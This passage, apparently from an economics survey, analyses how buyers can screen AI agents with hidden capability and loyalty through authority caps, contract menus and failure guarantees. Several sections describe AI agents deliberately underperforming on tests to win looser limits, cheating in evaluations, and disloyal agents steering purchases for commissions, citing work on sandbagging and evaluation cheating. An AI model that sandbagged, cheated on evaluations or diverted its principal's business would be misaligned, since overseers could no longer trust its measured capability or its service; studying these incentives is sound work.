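| Caps of 0.78 and 0.70 on offer, both agents take 0.78 | 0.0342 | 0.0557 | 0.0450 |
| Common cap of 0.737 | 0.0346 | 0.0544 | 0.0445 |
| Buyer knows each agent's type | 0.0342 | 0.0540 | 0.0441 |

The common cap achieves about 95% of the improvement that full knowledge would allow, and even the buyer who naively announces two caps gets about 90%. In this example, having a sensible limit matters far more than matching it to each agent, because the two ideal caps are close together and small errors around the ideal add little to the loss when it is a squared distance. Underperformance would do more harm if the strongest agents were much more biased than those just below them.

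*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) finds a similar division in a related problem. An agent privately knows which options are feasible and can reveal only some of them to a buyer, who then chooses among those. When one agent's options always include all of another's, the buyer's best rule is either the one they would use with full information or one that, over some range, gives no reward for a better proposal.

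AI developers already impose stricter conditions on systems that score higher on dangerous capabilities. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, including stricter isolation and monitoring, after the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, such a policy fails against a system that wants fewer restrictions and can choose its own score. But OpenAI's safeguards also protect against users who misuse the model, and that danger can grow with capability even if the model has no bias.

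### When agents in the middle are the most biased

In the third, mixed pattern, bias is low for the weakest and strongest agents and high for those in between. Its formula is b = 0.08 + 1.6x(1 − x), where x = 2c − 1 and capability c ranges from 0.5 to 1. As capability increases, the ideal cap rises to about 0.62, falls to about 0.52, then climbs to 0.92. The buyer cannot use the falling part. If all capabilities in the range are equally likely, its best schedule gives every agent with a capability between about 0.57 and 0.84 the same cap, 0.57.

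| Capability (c) | Bias (b) | Ideal cap | Best cap the buyer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The agents with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 are equally biased, but only the first gets a cap tighter than its ideal. If the buyer loosened that cap, the much more biased agent at 0.75 would underperform on the test to get the same one. The agent at 0.9 can prove that it is stronger than every agent in the shared group, so the buyer can treat it as it would with full knowledge. The test is still valuable because it lets the most capable and least biased agent earn wide authority.

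Proposition 3 also gives a way to calculate the best schedule for any pattern of bias. Let z be (1 − a)², where a is the cap. If capability doesn't limit the cap, the ideal z for an agent of capability c is its squared bias, b(c)². Because z falls as the cap rises, a cap that never falls with capability requires a z that never rises. The buyer therefore chooses the never-rising function z(c) with the smallest average squared difference from b(c)², while keeping z(c) at or above (1 − c)² so that no cap exceeds the agent's capability. The best cap is then 1 − √z(c). Economists call this procedure ironing because it flattens the stretches where b(c)² rises with capability.

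This method minimises a squared difference rather than the buyer's actual loss, but Bergemann and colleagues prove that both have the same solution. As z changes, the actual loss changes at 1/(4√z) times the rate of the squared difference. Agents that share a cap also share z, so this factor is the same for all of them and doesn't affect where the balance lies.

### Do agents choose their scores?

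The model assumes that agents respond strategically to tests. Bergemann and colleagues note that AI models have deliberately scored low when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings by the law firm CMS.

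An agent doesn't have to understand the situation to behave as the theory predicts. Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection could have the same effect. If modest scores bring looser limits, and therefore more business, providers may keep the versions of their agents that score modestly without asking why they do well. A provider could also manipulate the test, for example by submitting a cheaper model and switching to a stronger one after the buyer has set the limit. The buyer would then face the same problem even if the AI had no tendency to underperform.

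In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer (2025) models rational agents that underperform when doing so protects them from removal. Dyer also constructs a statistical test that uses a series of scores to distinguish hidden ability from real incompetence. If a buyer could always tell the two apart, it could give every agent its ideal cap on authority, whatever the relationship between capability and bias.

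A test that catches some deceptions and misses others would complicate the problem. It might detect an agent with capability 1 performing at 0.8, but miss smaller drops from 1 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 0.8. Bergemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third. Without this condition, a buyer cannot limit its search to schemes in which every agent reports its type truthfully. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves, in a related setting, that finding the best scheme is then NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

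### Can agents really not fake capability?

A model that cheats on a test can appear more capable than it is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time (METR, 2026). The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and that the institute reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its results.

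In the spending model, faking capability is often harmless, because an agent with capability 0.8 can't spend more than 0.8 and so gains nothing from a cap of 0.9. But faking can defeat the purpose of the test when bias is highest in the middle of the capability range. An agent with capability 0.75 should have a cap of 0.57. If it fakes a perfect score, its cap rises to 0.92 and it can spend the full 0.75. The buyer's expected loss rises from about 0.084 to 0.104. Outside the model, faking could do more damage, since an agent with access to systems it can't handle may make serious mistakes.

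### When bias varies among equally capable agents

AISI's results also cast doubt on the assumption that bias is an exact function of capability. Across developers, more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often, and AISI concludes that training methods strongly shape this behaviour. Cheating on a test differs from steering a buyer's purchases, but if training affects loyalty as strongly, two equally capable agents could have very different biases.

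The argument about caps still works when agents with the same capability differ in bias. These agents all choose the loosest cap they can get, whatever their bias, so the buyer has to give them the same one. The buyer's ideal cap for that group depends on their average squared bias, which replaces b² in the formulas. The buyer can no longer infer each agent's bias from an honest test, but the caps must still rise with capability for the same reason as before.

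Average squared bias gives extra weight to a few very biased agents, so a low average bias isn't enough to justify a loose cap. Suppose that all agents with capability 0.8 have a bias of 0.2, while among agents with capability 1, four in five have no bias and one in five has a bias of 0.5. The stronger agents have a lower average bias (0.1 against 0.2) but a higher average squared bias (0.05 against 0.04), so their ideal cap is tighter (0.776 against 0.8). If the buyer announced these caps, all the stronger agents would deliberately underperform to get the looser one. Even the unbiased agents would do this, because the looser cap would let them spend what the buyer needs when it needs a lot, so deliberate underperformance doesn't prove disloyalty.

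### Keeping promises and testing more than once

The buyer in the model also has to keep its word. Under the common cap of 0.75, an agent gains nothing by hiding its capability. But if it scores 1, which reveals a bias of 0.3, the buyer will want to cut its cap to 0.7. An agent that expects this cut will deliberately underperform on the test. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) finds that when the tester cannot commit to a policy in advance, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall, which can leave it unable to tell a test from the real task. A firm that publishes its limits and applies them to many agents has a reputation to protect, so it may find commitment easier than one that hires a single agent.

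Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static. The economics blog Knowledge Problem compares testing followed by deployment to a slow feedback loop that runs only once, and argues for systems that keep correcting themselves. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the theory to relationships in which agents change over time and the buyer can adjust payments, monitoring and permissions as it learns. The prospect of more authority later can then encourage good behaviour now. In one version of Tian's model, an agent's initial knowledge about itself becomes steadily less relevant, and the buyer gradually relaxes the restrictions it imposed because of that knowledge. Restrictions that deal with hidden actions may have to stay. These results give some support for extending an agent's authority in stages, but they do not imply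 that authority should always increase.

### What caps leave out

Bergemann and colleagues note that a cap is not always the best set of permissions, although it came close in their simulations. More importantly, their buyer can only permit or forbid actions. It cannot pay an agent, charge it or make its reward depend on the outcome.

If the buyer could observe both what the agent spent and what it should have spent, the buyer could set a reward for each combination of the two and get exactly the spending it wanted. In the packaging example, the buyer would have to learn the supplier's lowest price later. If the buyer could observe neither, no reward would influence the agent's behavior.

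Rewards can change the result even when the buyer can observe only the spending. A developer can give an AI system reward during training using almost no resources, so it could offer capable agents a bonus large enough to make them reveal their capability. Weaker agents couldn't claim the bonus because they couldn't pass the test. The conclusion that testing is useless when bias rises with capability therefore holds only if the buyer can offer nothing but permissions.

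A buyer who pays such a bonus in money has to consider whether it is worth the cost. The earlier agent with capability 1 and bias 0.3 underperforms to get a cap of 0.78 instead of 0.7. Suppose the agent's provider shares its preferences and puts the same monetary value on a unit of loss as the buyer does. Compared with the 0.78 cap, the 0.7 cap raises the provider's loss by about 0.025 and lowers the buyer's by only 0.0017, so the buyer would have to pay roughly 14 times what it gained.

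A charge on spending works better than a cap. If the buyer replaces the cap of 0.78 with a charge of 0.6 per unit spent, an agent with a bias of 0.3 chooses exactly the right amount. The buyer can return the average charge as a fixed payment and add 0.043 to make the provider as well off as it was under the cap. The buyer's loss falls by 0.056, so the buyer gains about 0.013 overall. The agent with capability 0.8 cannot take this contract because it cannot pass the required test.

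## Menus of contracts for two hidden traits

The contracts in the last section limited or priced only the agent's spending, and were mostly designed for agents whose bias followed from their capability. A buyer who faces all four types of agent needs a menu that deals with both traits at once. Economists have mostly studied this problem through models of a monopolist who sells two goods and cannot see how much each customer values either one. The seller in these models corresponds to the buyer of AI services, and each good corresponds to a contract term. A customer who values a good highly corresponds to a provider that finds the term easy to accept.

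### Why the types have no fixed order

Rochet and Stole work through a small version of the seller's problem. The goods cost nothing to make. A customer with values (a, b) who receives x units of the first good and y units of the second gets a benefit, measured in money, of

ax + by − (x² + y²)/2.

Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the customer's ideal bundle is *a* units of the first good and *b* units of the second. The seller offers a few bundles, each at a fixed price.

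Suppose one customer has values (2, 2) for two goods and another has values (4, 1). A bundle of two units of each good is worth 4 to the (2, 2) customer and 6 to the (4, 1) customer. A bundle of one unit of the first good and three of the second is worth 3 to the (2, 2) customer and 2 to the (4, 1) customer, so neither customer values every bundle more than the other does.

With one hidden trait and single crossing, the seller knows in advance which customers will be tempted by a bundle meant for someone else. With two hidden traits, who is tempted by which bundle depends on what the bundles contain, so the seller has to work out both at the same time. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, gives this as the reason models with several traits are still hard to solve.

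### Three outcomes with two types

Suppose half of the customers have values (2, 1) and half have values (3, 2). If the seller could see their values, it would sell each customer their ideal bundle for its full worth, which is 2.5 for the first type and 6.5 for the second. When the values are hidden, the (3, 2) customer would gain 3 by buying the cheaper bundle. The seller does best by cutting that bundle to one unit of the first good and none of the second, at a price of 1.5. The (3, 2) customer would gain only 1 from it, so the seller can charge 5.5 for that customer's ideal bundle, leaving them a rent of 1. This works like screening for a single trait, because one customer values both goods more than the other does.

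Now suppose the values are (3, 1) and (1, 4). The seller can offer each customer's ideal bundle at its full worth to that customer, 5 and 8.5. The (1, 4) customer would get a benefit of only 2 from the bundle priced at 5, and the (3, 1) customer would be worse off with the other bundle even if it were free. So the seller earns as much as it would if it could see everyone's values.

The customers with values (2, 2) and (4, 1) fall in between. If the seller priced each customer's ideal bundle at its full value to that customer, the (4, 1) customer would gain 2 by buying the (2, 2) customer's bundle. The seller can prevent this by changing the (2, 2) customer's bundle to 1.2 units of the first good and 2.4 of the second. Both customers value this bundle at 3.6, so at that price the (4, 1) customer gains nothing by switching. The seller pays no rent and gives up 0.4 of the 4 it could have earned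 from the (2, 2) customer. That customer gets more of the second good than is ideal, which would not happen in the standard model with one trait.

The seller can find out which case applies with a short calculation. Let the two customers' values be s = (s₁, s₂) and t = (t₁, t₂), where s has the smaller sum of squares, and write |s|² for s₁² + s₂² and s·t for s₁t₁ + s₂t₂. If the seller offers customer s the ideal bundle at a price equal to its full worth to s, customer t would gain s·t − |s|² by buying it. When this gain is zero or less, the seller doesn't need to leave rents or distort the bundles.

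When customer s's bundle would leave customer t a positive rent, the seller weighs the benefit of the bundle against that rent. If the two types are equally common, the best bundle for customer s is 2s − t, which leaves customer t a rent of 3s·t − 2|s|² − |t|². If this formula gives a negative number, the seller instead changes the bundle only until the rent reaches zero.

| Values | \|s\|² | s·t | (2\|s\|² + \|t\|²)/3 | Result |
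|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (3, 2) | 5 | 8 | 7.67 | s·t is above both thresholds: distortion and rent |
| (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 8 | 10 | 11 | s·t is between them: distortion, no rent |
| (3, 1) and (1, 4) | 10 | 7 | 12.33 | s·t is below both: no distortion, no rent |

### How correlation changes the best menu

Armstrong and Rochet (1999), in *Multi-dimensional screening*, solved the problem for four types, where each of two traits is either high or low. To see how correlation matters in such a model, suppose each of two goods is worth 2 to half of the customers and 3 to the other half. The shares of the four types follow the earlier two-by-two table, with φ now the correlation between a customer's two values. A seller who could see the values would earn 6.5 per customer regardless of the correlation.

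In the best menu for hidden values, customers always get three units of any good they value at 3. The seller has to choose two other quantities:

- x, the amount of each good in the bundle for (2, 2) customers
- y, the amount of the less valued good in the bundles for (3, 2) and (2, 3) customers

A customer who values one good at 3 could buy the (2, 2) bundle and would gain x, so the seller must leave that customer a rent of x. A (3, 3) customer could buy one of the mixed bundles and would gain y on top of that, so its rent is x + y. Balancing these rents against the value of the goods gives, for φ between −0.2 and 1/3,

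x = 3/2 − (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) and y = 2 − (1 + φ)/(2(1 − φ)).

Below −0.2, the seller stops serving (2, 2) customers. Above 1/3, both x and y equal 1.

| φ | x | y | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no such customers | 2 | 6.50 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 1.88 | 5.91 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.13 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1 | no such customers | 5.00 |

Negative correlation helps the seller in two ways. It makes (2, 2) customers rare, so the seller loses little by giving them a poor bundle or none. It also makes (3, 3) customers rare, so the seller gives up little rent to them when the mixed bundles are generous.

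When φ is above 1/3, the seller can do no better than to sell each good from a separate menu. Separate menus earn 5 whatever the correlation, so they are attractive to a seller who doesn't know φ, a case the economist Gabriel Carroll has studied.

### When one of the four types is missing

In *Three-Types Models of Multidimensional Screening*, Brighi and D'Amato (2005) study a hired agent that carries out two activities and may be efficient at both, one or neither. They remove one type at a time and solve for the best menu of contracts in each case.

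In the second section's packaging market, buyers dropped the agents that were both unskilled and disloyal. In Brighi and D'Amato's model, this corresponds to removing the type that is inefficient at both activities. If the two activities are otherwise alike, the two specialists, each efficient at only one activity, then earn no rent. Only the agent that is efficient at both earns rent, and the employer limits it by asking each specialist for less than the ideal amount of its weaker activity.

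If instead no agent is good at both activities, the two specialists do the ideal amount of each. They still earn rents, because either could pose as the agent that is good at neither.

The correlation φ is −0.5 in both of these markets if the three remaining types are equally common. But the seller of two goods would lose different amounts to hidden information. With values of 2 and 3 as before, hidden information would reduce its earnings from 7.33 to 6.75 if no customer had low values for both goods, and from 5.67 to 4.67 if no customer had high values for both. A buyer therefore needs to know which types are scarce as well as how the traits correlate.

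Removing one of the specialists makes the problem much easier. Without skilled-disloyal agents, for instance, the other three types could be ranked from best to worst, and the buyer could screen them almost as if they differed in only one trait.

In standard screening theory, the best type gets an undistorted contract. Brighi and D'Amato also find that this result can fail when the two activities differ greatly. In one case with no doubly inefficient agent, the employer asks the doubly efficient agent for more than the ideal amount of one activity, and a specialist gets the undistorted contract.

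### Why weak types often share a contract

So far each trait has taken only two values. When each trait can take many values, some pooling is hard to avoid even when the seller has as many terms as there are traits.

One reason is that a seller of several goods loses little revenue by turning away the customers who value them least. Suppose a seller offers a single package, and customers' values for it are spread evenly between 2 and 4. If the seller raises the price from 2 to 2.1, it loses 5% of its customers, and revenue per potential customer falls from 2 to 1.995. Now suppose the package contains two goods, each with a value spread evenly and independently between 1 and 2. The total still ranges from 2 to 4, but few customers have low values for both goods. The same price rise loses only 0.5% of customers, and revenue per potential customer rises to about 2.09. Mark Armstrong showed in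 1996 that sellers of several goods typically gain by excluding some customers.

Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, find a further kind of pooling among customers who do buy. In their model a product has two qualities, and a customer's benefit is the sum of each quality multiplied by the value the customer puts on it. Consider customers with values (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2). Any product is worth as much to the (2, 2) customer as it is to the other two on average. The seller would like to win over the (2, 2) customer without leaving the other two any gain, but any product and price that leave the (2, 2) customer a gain also leave one for at least one of the others. Near the bottom of the market, the seller's best compromise is to sell all three the same product.

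Customers with high values for both qualities get products that fit their tastes, while those with low values get a more standard product. According to Rochet, later work corrected the exact product range in one of the 1998 examples but confirmed this pattern. He conjectures that the pattern is quite general.

Weak candidates are the most likely to choose the same contract from an AI buyer's menu. One provider might be slightly more skilled and another slightly more loyal, but both would take the standard terms. This overlap matters less if the buyer mainly wants to distinguish skilled, loyal agents from skilled, disloyal ones, as long as some term in the contract responds to loyalty.

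### A contract term for each trait

Return to the providers in the first section, where a unit of work costs a skilled provider 2 and an unskilled one 4. Suppose the contract can also require inspections of the provider's records. Each inspection costs a loyal provider 1 in staff time and a disloyal provider 3, because it puts side income at risk. (A warranty could play the same role if disloyal agents failed more often.) The buyer offers three contracts:

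- a large job of three units with no inspections, which pays 6
- a small job of one unit with two inspections, which pays 6
- a large job of three units with two inspections, which pays 10

| Provider | Large job, no inspections | Small job, inspected | Large job, inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Skilled-disloyal | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Unskilled-loyal | −6 | 0 | −4 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | −6 | −4 | −8 |

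Under the earlier convention for ties, the skilled-loyal provider takes the large inspected job, the skilled-disloyal provider takes the uninspected one, and the unskilled-loyal provider takes the small job. The unskilled-disloyal provider declines all three. If the buyer wants no disloyal agents, it can withdraw the uninspected job without changing any other provider's choice.

Only the skilled-loyal provider earns a rent of 2, because it could take the small inspected job instead. If half of the providers are skilled and half are loyal, the buyer pays an average rent of (1 + φ)/2 per provider, which is 0.8 when φ is 0.6 and 0.2 when φ is −0.6. Negative correlation makes this menu cheaper for the same reason it helped the seller of two goods. Few providers have both advantages, and a provider with only one would gain nothing by taking the contract meant for the opposite type.

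The inspections have to outweigh what a provider gains from disloyalty. If disloyal providers also earned a flat commission of 3 on any job, all four types would still make the same choices from the full menu. But if the buyer then withdrew the uninspected job, the skilled-disloyal provider would take an inspected one and earn 1. To prevent this, the buyer would need to add a third inspection to both remaining contracts and raise the pay by 1 to cover what it costs loyal providers.

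Without inspections, the menu sorts providers only by skill, as in the first section. Because skill and loyalty are negatively correlated, at φ = −0.6 four out of five providers that take the large job are disloyal, and the buyer cannot tell which ones are loyal. The same negative correlation made screening cheap when loyalty had its own term.

### When one term has to sort both traits

Loyalty or disloyalty may also change the cost of work. A disloyal provider might earn a commission on every unit, or a loyal one might accept lower pay, perhaps because its customers own it as a cooperative. The amount of work then depends on both traits. The table shows each provider's net cost per unit if loyalty or disloyalty changes that cost by 2, as much as the difference in skill does.

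| Provider | Flat commission for disloyal providers | Commission of 2 per unit for disloyal providers | Loyal providers accept 2 less per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Skilled-disloyal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unskilled-loyal | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Providers with the same net cost rank the jobs the same way, so the buyer cannot tell those providers apart. Rochet and Stole describe the equivalent case for a seller of one good, where only the sum of a customer's two traits affects what the customer buys.

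The correlation determines how many providers the menu fails to tell apart. If loyal providers accept less pay, the menu pools skilled-disloyal providers with unskilled-loyal ones. These two types make up (1 − φ)/2 of the market, or 80% when φ is −0.6, so a strong negative correlation hides most disloyal providers. If disloyal providers earn a commission per unit, the menu instead pools skilled-loyal providers with unskilled-disloyal ones, who together make up only 20% of the same market. The skilled-disloyal providers, who make up 40%, then have the lowest net cost, and a larger job would expose them, as in the first section.

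Equal effects are a special case. If the commission were 1 per unit, the four net costs would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the buyer could in principle separate all the types by the amount of work alone. But the buyer would have to know the size of the commission to interpret a provider's choice. If commissions varied among providers, a net cost of 2 might again belong to either a skilled, loyal provider or an unskilled one with a large commission.

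### Flat commissions, low fees and lotteries

A flat commission affects whether a provider takes any job, but not which job it prefers. The large job costs a skilled provider 6, so a loyal one needs a fee of at least 6. A disloyal one that also receives a flat commission of 3 would accept any fee above 3. If the buyer bargains the fee down to 5, only the disloyal provider stays. A low fee therefore selects for disloyalty, even though a provider's choice between jobs doesn't reveal it.

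Rochet and Stole study models in which a second trait affects only whether people take part. Under some assumptions about how the traits are distributed, they find that the principal should distort quantities less than in the standard model, because more people take part when they keep more profit. A buyer has an extra reason to leave providers more profit if the loyal ones would be the first to drop out.

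They also point out that a principal might screen for such a trait by sometimes turning people away at random. Suppose a buyer offers skilled providers a choice between the large job for certain at a payment of 6 and a 90% chance of the same job at 6.10. The loyal provider would earn nothing from the certain job and an average of 0.09 from the lottery, so it takes the lottery. The disloyal provider would earn 3 from the certain job and an average of 2.79 from the lottery, so it takes the certain job. The disloyal provider has more to lose from being turned away because it would also lose the commission.

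The buyer can do little with this information about disloyalty, even though it appears to cost very little to get, because the buyer has promised the certain job to the provider that chose it. If that provider expects to be refused the job afterwards, or to be supervised so closely that it loses more than 0.21, it will choose the lottery, as loyal providers do. Making the lottery riskier would let the buyer supervise more closely, but the buyer would then turn away loyal providers more often. Rochet and Stole add that the lottery doesn't screen at all if a provider can reapply anonymously until it is accepted.

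### Workers who enjoy the job

The closest human counterpart to a provider with hidden skill and loyalty may be a worker with hidden ability and motivation. Barigozzi and Burani (2013), in *Intrinsic Motivation in the Labor Market*, model a firm that can set only effort and pay. A worker who exerts effort e for a wage w gets

w − θe²/2 + γe,

where θ is low for able workers and γ measures how much a motivated worker enjoys contributing. The firm earns e − w.

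Ability and motivation both lower the cost of effort, but ability matters more at high effort, while motivation lowers the cost of each unit by the same amount. Suppose θ is 1 for able workers and 1.5 for less able ones, and γ is 0.1 for motivated workers and 0 for the rest. If the four types are equally common, the formulas in the paper give the following menu.

| Worker | Effort | Wage |
|---|---|---|
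| Able, motivated | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Able, unmotivated | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Less able, motivated | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Less able, unmotivated | 0.47 | 0.16 |

All four types choose different contracts, even though the contracts have only one term besides pay. If motivation were much stronger, with γ at 0.5, the firm would ideally want the same effort from able, unmotivated workers as from less able, motivated ones. Barigozzi and Burani find that the firm pools these two types whenever ability and motivation matter about equally. In the published version, *Screening Workers for Ability and Motivation* (2016), they conclude that the firm separates all types when this is feasible, because it would earn less by pooling or excluding some of them. In the 2013 version, they assume that the two traits are independent, but note that the same kinds of menu remain relevant when the traits are correlated.

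Whether an AI provider would reveal itself in the same way depends on what represents motivation in the formula. If loyal providers enjoyed serving the buyer, they would choose the larger jobs, which the buyer would be glad to give them. But a commission of 0.1 per unit has the same effect in the formula as enjoyment. If disloyal providers receive that commission, the first row of the table describes a skilled-disloyal provider and the second a skilled-loyal one, so the disloyal provider reveals itself by choosing more work for more pay.

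Barigozzi and Burani's firm values a unit of effort equally from every worker, so it is willing to ask motivated workers for more. A buyer values a skilled but disloyal agent's work less than a loyal agent's, and so wants a menu that gives the disloyal agent the smaller job. Single crossing rules out such a menu, so the buyer usually does best by giving both agents the same job. The buyer also can't exclude the disloyal agent, because that agent gains from any contract the loyal one would accept.

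Barigozzi and Burani also find that the firm earns more when differences in motivation matter more than differences in ability, because motivated workers donate some of their labour. An AI provider that earns a commission from a supplier may similarly charge little or nothing, but the supplier expects something in return.

### Managers who want a bigger firm

In *Multidimensional screening with complementary activities*, Borges, Laussel and Correia-da-Silva (2013) consider a trait closer to disloyalty. A regulator sets terms for a monopoly whose manager may be efficient or inefficient, and may care only about money or also about running a large firm, which they call empire building. The regulator can observe the firm's output and unit cost, but unit cost depends on both the manager's efficiency and the effort put into reducing it.

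The regulator can set two contract terms, output and cost, to screen managers on two hidden traits, taste for size and efficiency. Borges and colleagues find that the regulator can use output to identify empire builders and cost to identify efficient managers only if the two traits vary by similar amounts. If the taste for size varies much more than efficiency, an inefficient empire builder produces more than an efficient money-seeker, and at a lower cost per unit. If efficiency varies much more, the efficient money-seeker produces more and has the lower cost. The correlation between the traits also affects the menu.

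The two terms are confounded because a cost reduction is worth more to a firm that produces more. A manager who wants a large firm therefore has more reason to cut costs and can look efficient as a result. Having as many terms as traits is not enough to tell the traits apart if both traits affect each term.

A provider that earns a commission on every purchase its agent makes resembles an empire builder. It wants to handle more purchases, and the more it handles, the more it gains from making the agent faster and cheaper. A buyer who judged it by volume and cost would take it for a skilled provider. The risk of this mistake is greatest when commissions vary more across providers than skill does, as they might if the providers all built their agents on similar models. An unskilled-disloyal provider could then win a larger contract, at a lower cost per purchase, than a skilled-loyal one.

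The comparison has limits. The regulator in the model doesn't mind that a manager enjoys running a large firm, as long as the firm produces cheaply, whereas a buyer would object to extra volume that comes with steered purchases. Also, a provider whose side income doesn't grow with the number of purchases, such as one that receives an annual fee from a supplier, has no special reason to seek volume or cut costs, so neither of the regulator's two terms would reveal it.

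## Guarantees that pay out when the agent fails

Under a guarantee, the provider agrees to pay the buyer a fixed sum after each failure the buyer can prove, and charges a higher price in return. The provider gains from this only if its agent fails rarely enough that the higher price covers the payouts. A guarantee might therefore expose even a provider that receives a flat annual fee from a supplier, if its agent fails more often than a loyal one.

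### Who takes the guarantee

Suppose a buyer offers a plain contract at a fixed price and a guaranteed contract that pays 3 more but requires the provider to pay the buyer 100 if the agent provably fails, for example by ordering the wrong goods or missing a delivery date. Skilled-loyal agents fail on 2% of jobs, so the guarantee costs their providers 2 per job on average and brings in 3. Unskilled-loyal agents fail on 20% of jobs and unskilled-disloyal agents on 25%, so their providers would lose an average of 17 and 22 per job by taking the guarantee, and they choose the plain contract.

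The choice of a skilled-disloyal provider depends on how often its agent provably fails.

| Failure rate of skilled-disloyal agents | Their provider's gain from the guarantee | Who takes the guarantee | Supplements that separate the two skilled types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 − 5 = −2 | Skilled-loyal only | 2 to 5, attracting only the loyal |
| 2% | 3 − 2 = 1 | Both skilled types | None |
| 1% | 3 − 1 = 2 | Both skilled types | 1 to 2, attracting only the disloyal |

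A failure rate of 5% is plausible if the agent steers orders to a favoured supplier that often delivers late. If that supplier is as punctual as any other, the rate is 2% and the guarantee screens only for skill. The buyer then has to infer loyalty from skill, as after a skill test.

The 1% case can arise when the favoured supplier is expensive but reliable. A loyal agent might choose a cheaper supplier that delivers late slightly more often. At a supplement of 3, both skilled types take the guarantee. If the buyer cuts the supplement to 1.50, only the disloyal provider still takes it.

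More generally, suppose the guarantee pays the buyer G after a provable failure and adds s to the price. A provider whose agent provably fails at rate f gains s − fG on average, so it offers the guarantee when f is below s/G. The buyer needs s/G to lie between the failure rates of skilled-loyal and skilled-disloyal agents to attract providers of the former and deter providers of the latter. This is possible only if disloyalty raises the rate of provable failure. A flat commission makes no difference, as with the choice between jobs.

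The condition concerns failures the buyer can prove, which may be far fewer than those that occur. If skilled-disloyal agents fail on 5% of jobs but the buyer can prove only two in five of those failures, the guarantee again screens for skill alone. False alarms also weaken the screening. If the buyer's checks catch half of all failures and wrongly flag 1% of successful jobs, the apparent failure rates are about 2% for skilled-loyal agents and 3.5% for skilled-disloyal ones, instead of 2% and 5%, so fewer supplements separate the two types.

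A guarantee also orders the four types by failure rate, whereas they had no order in the last section. In the 5% case, the rates are 2%, 5%, 20% and 25%. The buyer could use this order to learn more by adding a small guarantee that pays the buyer 10 if the agent fails, in exchange for a supplement of 1. The skilled-disloyal provider would take the small guarantee and gain 0.50. The skilled-loyal provider would gain 0.80 from it but 1 from the large one, and the unskilled providers would still choose the plain contract.

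These choices depend on the gap between the two prices. Once buyers realise the best providers have left the plain contract, they may offer less for it. If the plain price falls by more than 2 and the guaranteed price stays the same, the gap exceeds 5 and the skilled-disloyal provider takes the large guarantee too.

Keeping disloyal providers out altogether requires a larger payout. Suppose the buyer offers only a guaranteed contract, at a price that just covers a skilled-loyal provider's costs. A skilled-disloyal provider has the same working costs and pays out 3 more on average for each 100 of guaranteed payout, but it also collects side income. If that income is 6 per job, the provider still earns 3 when the payout is 100, so it accepts. The buyer would have to raise the payout above 200 to deter it.

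### When a disloyal provider can choose to behave

A provider may be able to choose, for each job, whether its agent serves the buyer or someone else. Suppose a skilled agent fails on 2% of jobs when it serves the buyer and on 5% when it diverts business to a favoured supplier. Diversion earns the provider g. The provider's profits, compared with serving the buyer under the plain contract, are as follows.

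| Contract | Serves the buyer | Diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | g |
| Guaranteed | 1 | g − 2 |

The provider never diverts under the guarantee, because doing so always earns it 2 less than diverting under the plain contract. It takes the guarantee and serves the buyer if g is less than 1, and takes the plain contract and diverts if g is more than 1. A provider that takes the guarantee may therefore still be willing to divert for more money. The buyer doesn't need to know this for the current job, but the same provider might divert on a later job if a supplier offers a larger commission.

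A higher supplement leads more providers to serve the buyer. At 4.90, providers that would gain up to 2.90 from diversion take the guarantee and serve the buyer instead. But the buyer also pays 1.90 more to every skilled-loyal provider, which would have served it anyway.

The buyer could instead withdraw the plain contract. A provider that can choose only the guarantee compares 1 with g − 2, so it serves the buyer when g is less than 3. Providers with gains between 1 and 3 stop diverting, and the buyer doesn't have to raise the supplement. But providers with gains above 3 now take the guarantee and divert, so the buyer can no longer identify them by their choice of contract.

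### When one contract is better than a menu

*Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2021) proves that a buyer in a broad class of settings does best by offering a single contract. In the model, the buyer sees the outcome but not the provider's effort. Both sides care only about average profit, and minimal effort costs the provider nothing or even brings it a private benefit, such as a commission. The provider also has limited liability, which here means the payment it receives can never be negative.

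With only two outcomes, such as success and failure, the result holds for any set of types, however common each one is, so the correlation between skill and loyalty does not affect it. With more outcomes, the result requires that all types agree on which contracts give stronger incentives.

This seems to conflict with the two-contract menu above, which separates types. To compare them, suppose the plain contract pays 100. The guaranteed contract then pays 103 after a success and 3 after a failure, so it satisfies limited liability. The table shows what happens in the 5% case if the buyer withdraws the plain contract and agents behave as before.

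| Provider | Average pay with both contracts on offer | Average pay with only the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 101 | 101 |
| Skilled-disloyal | 100 | 98 |
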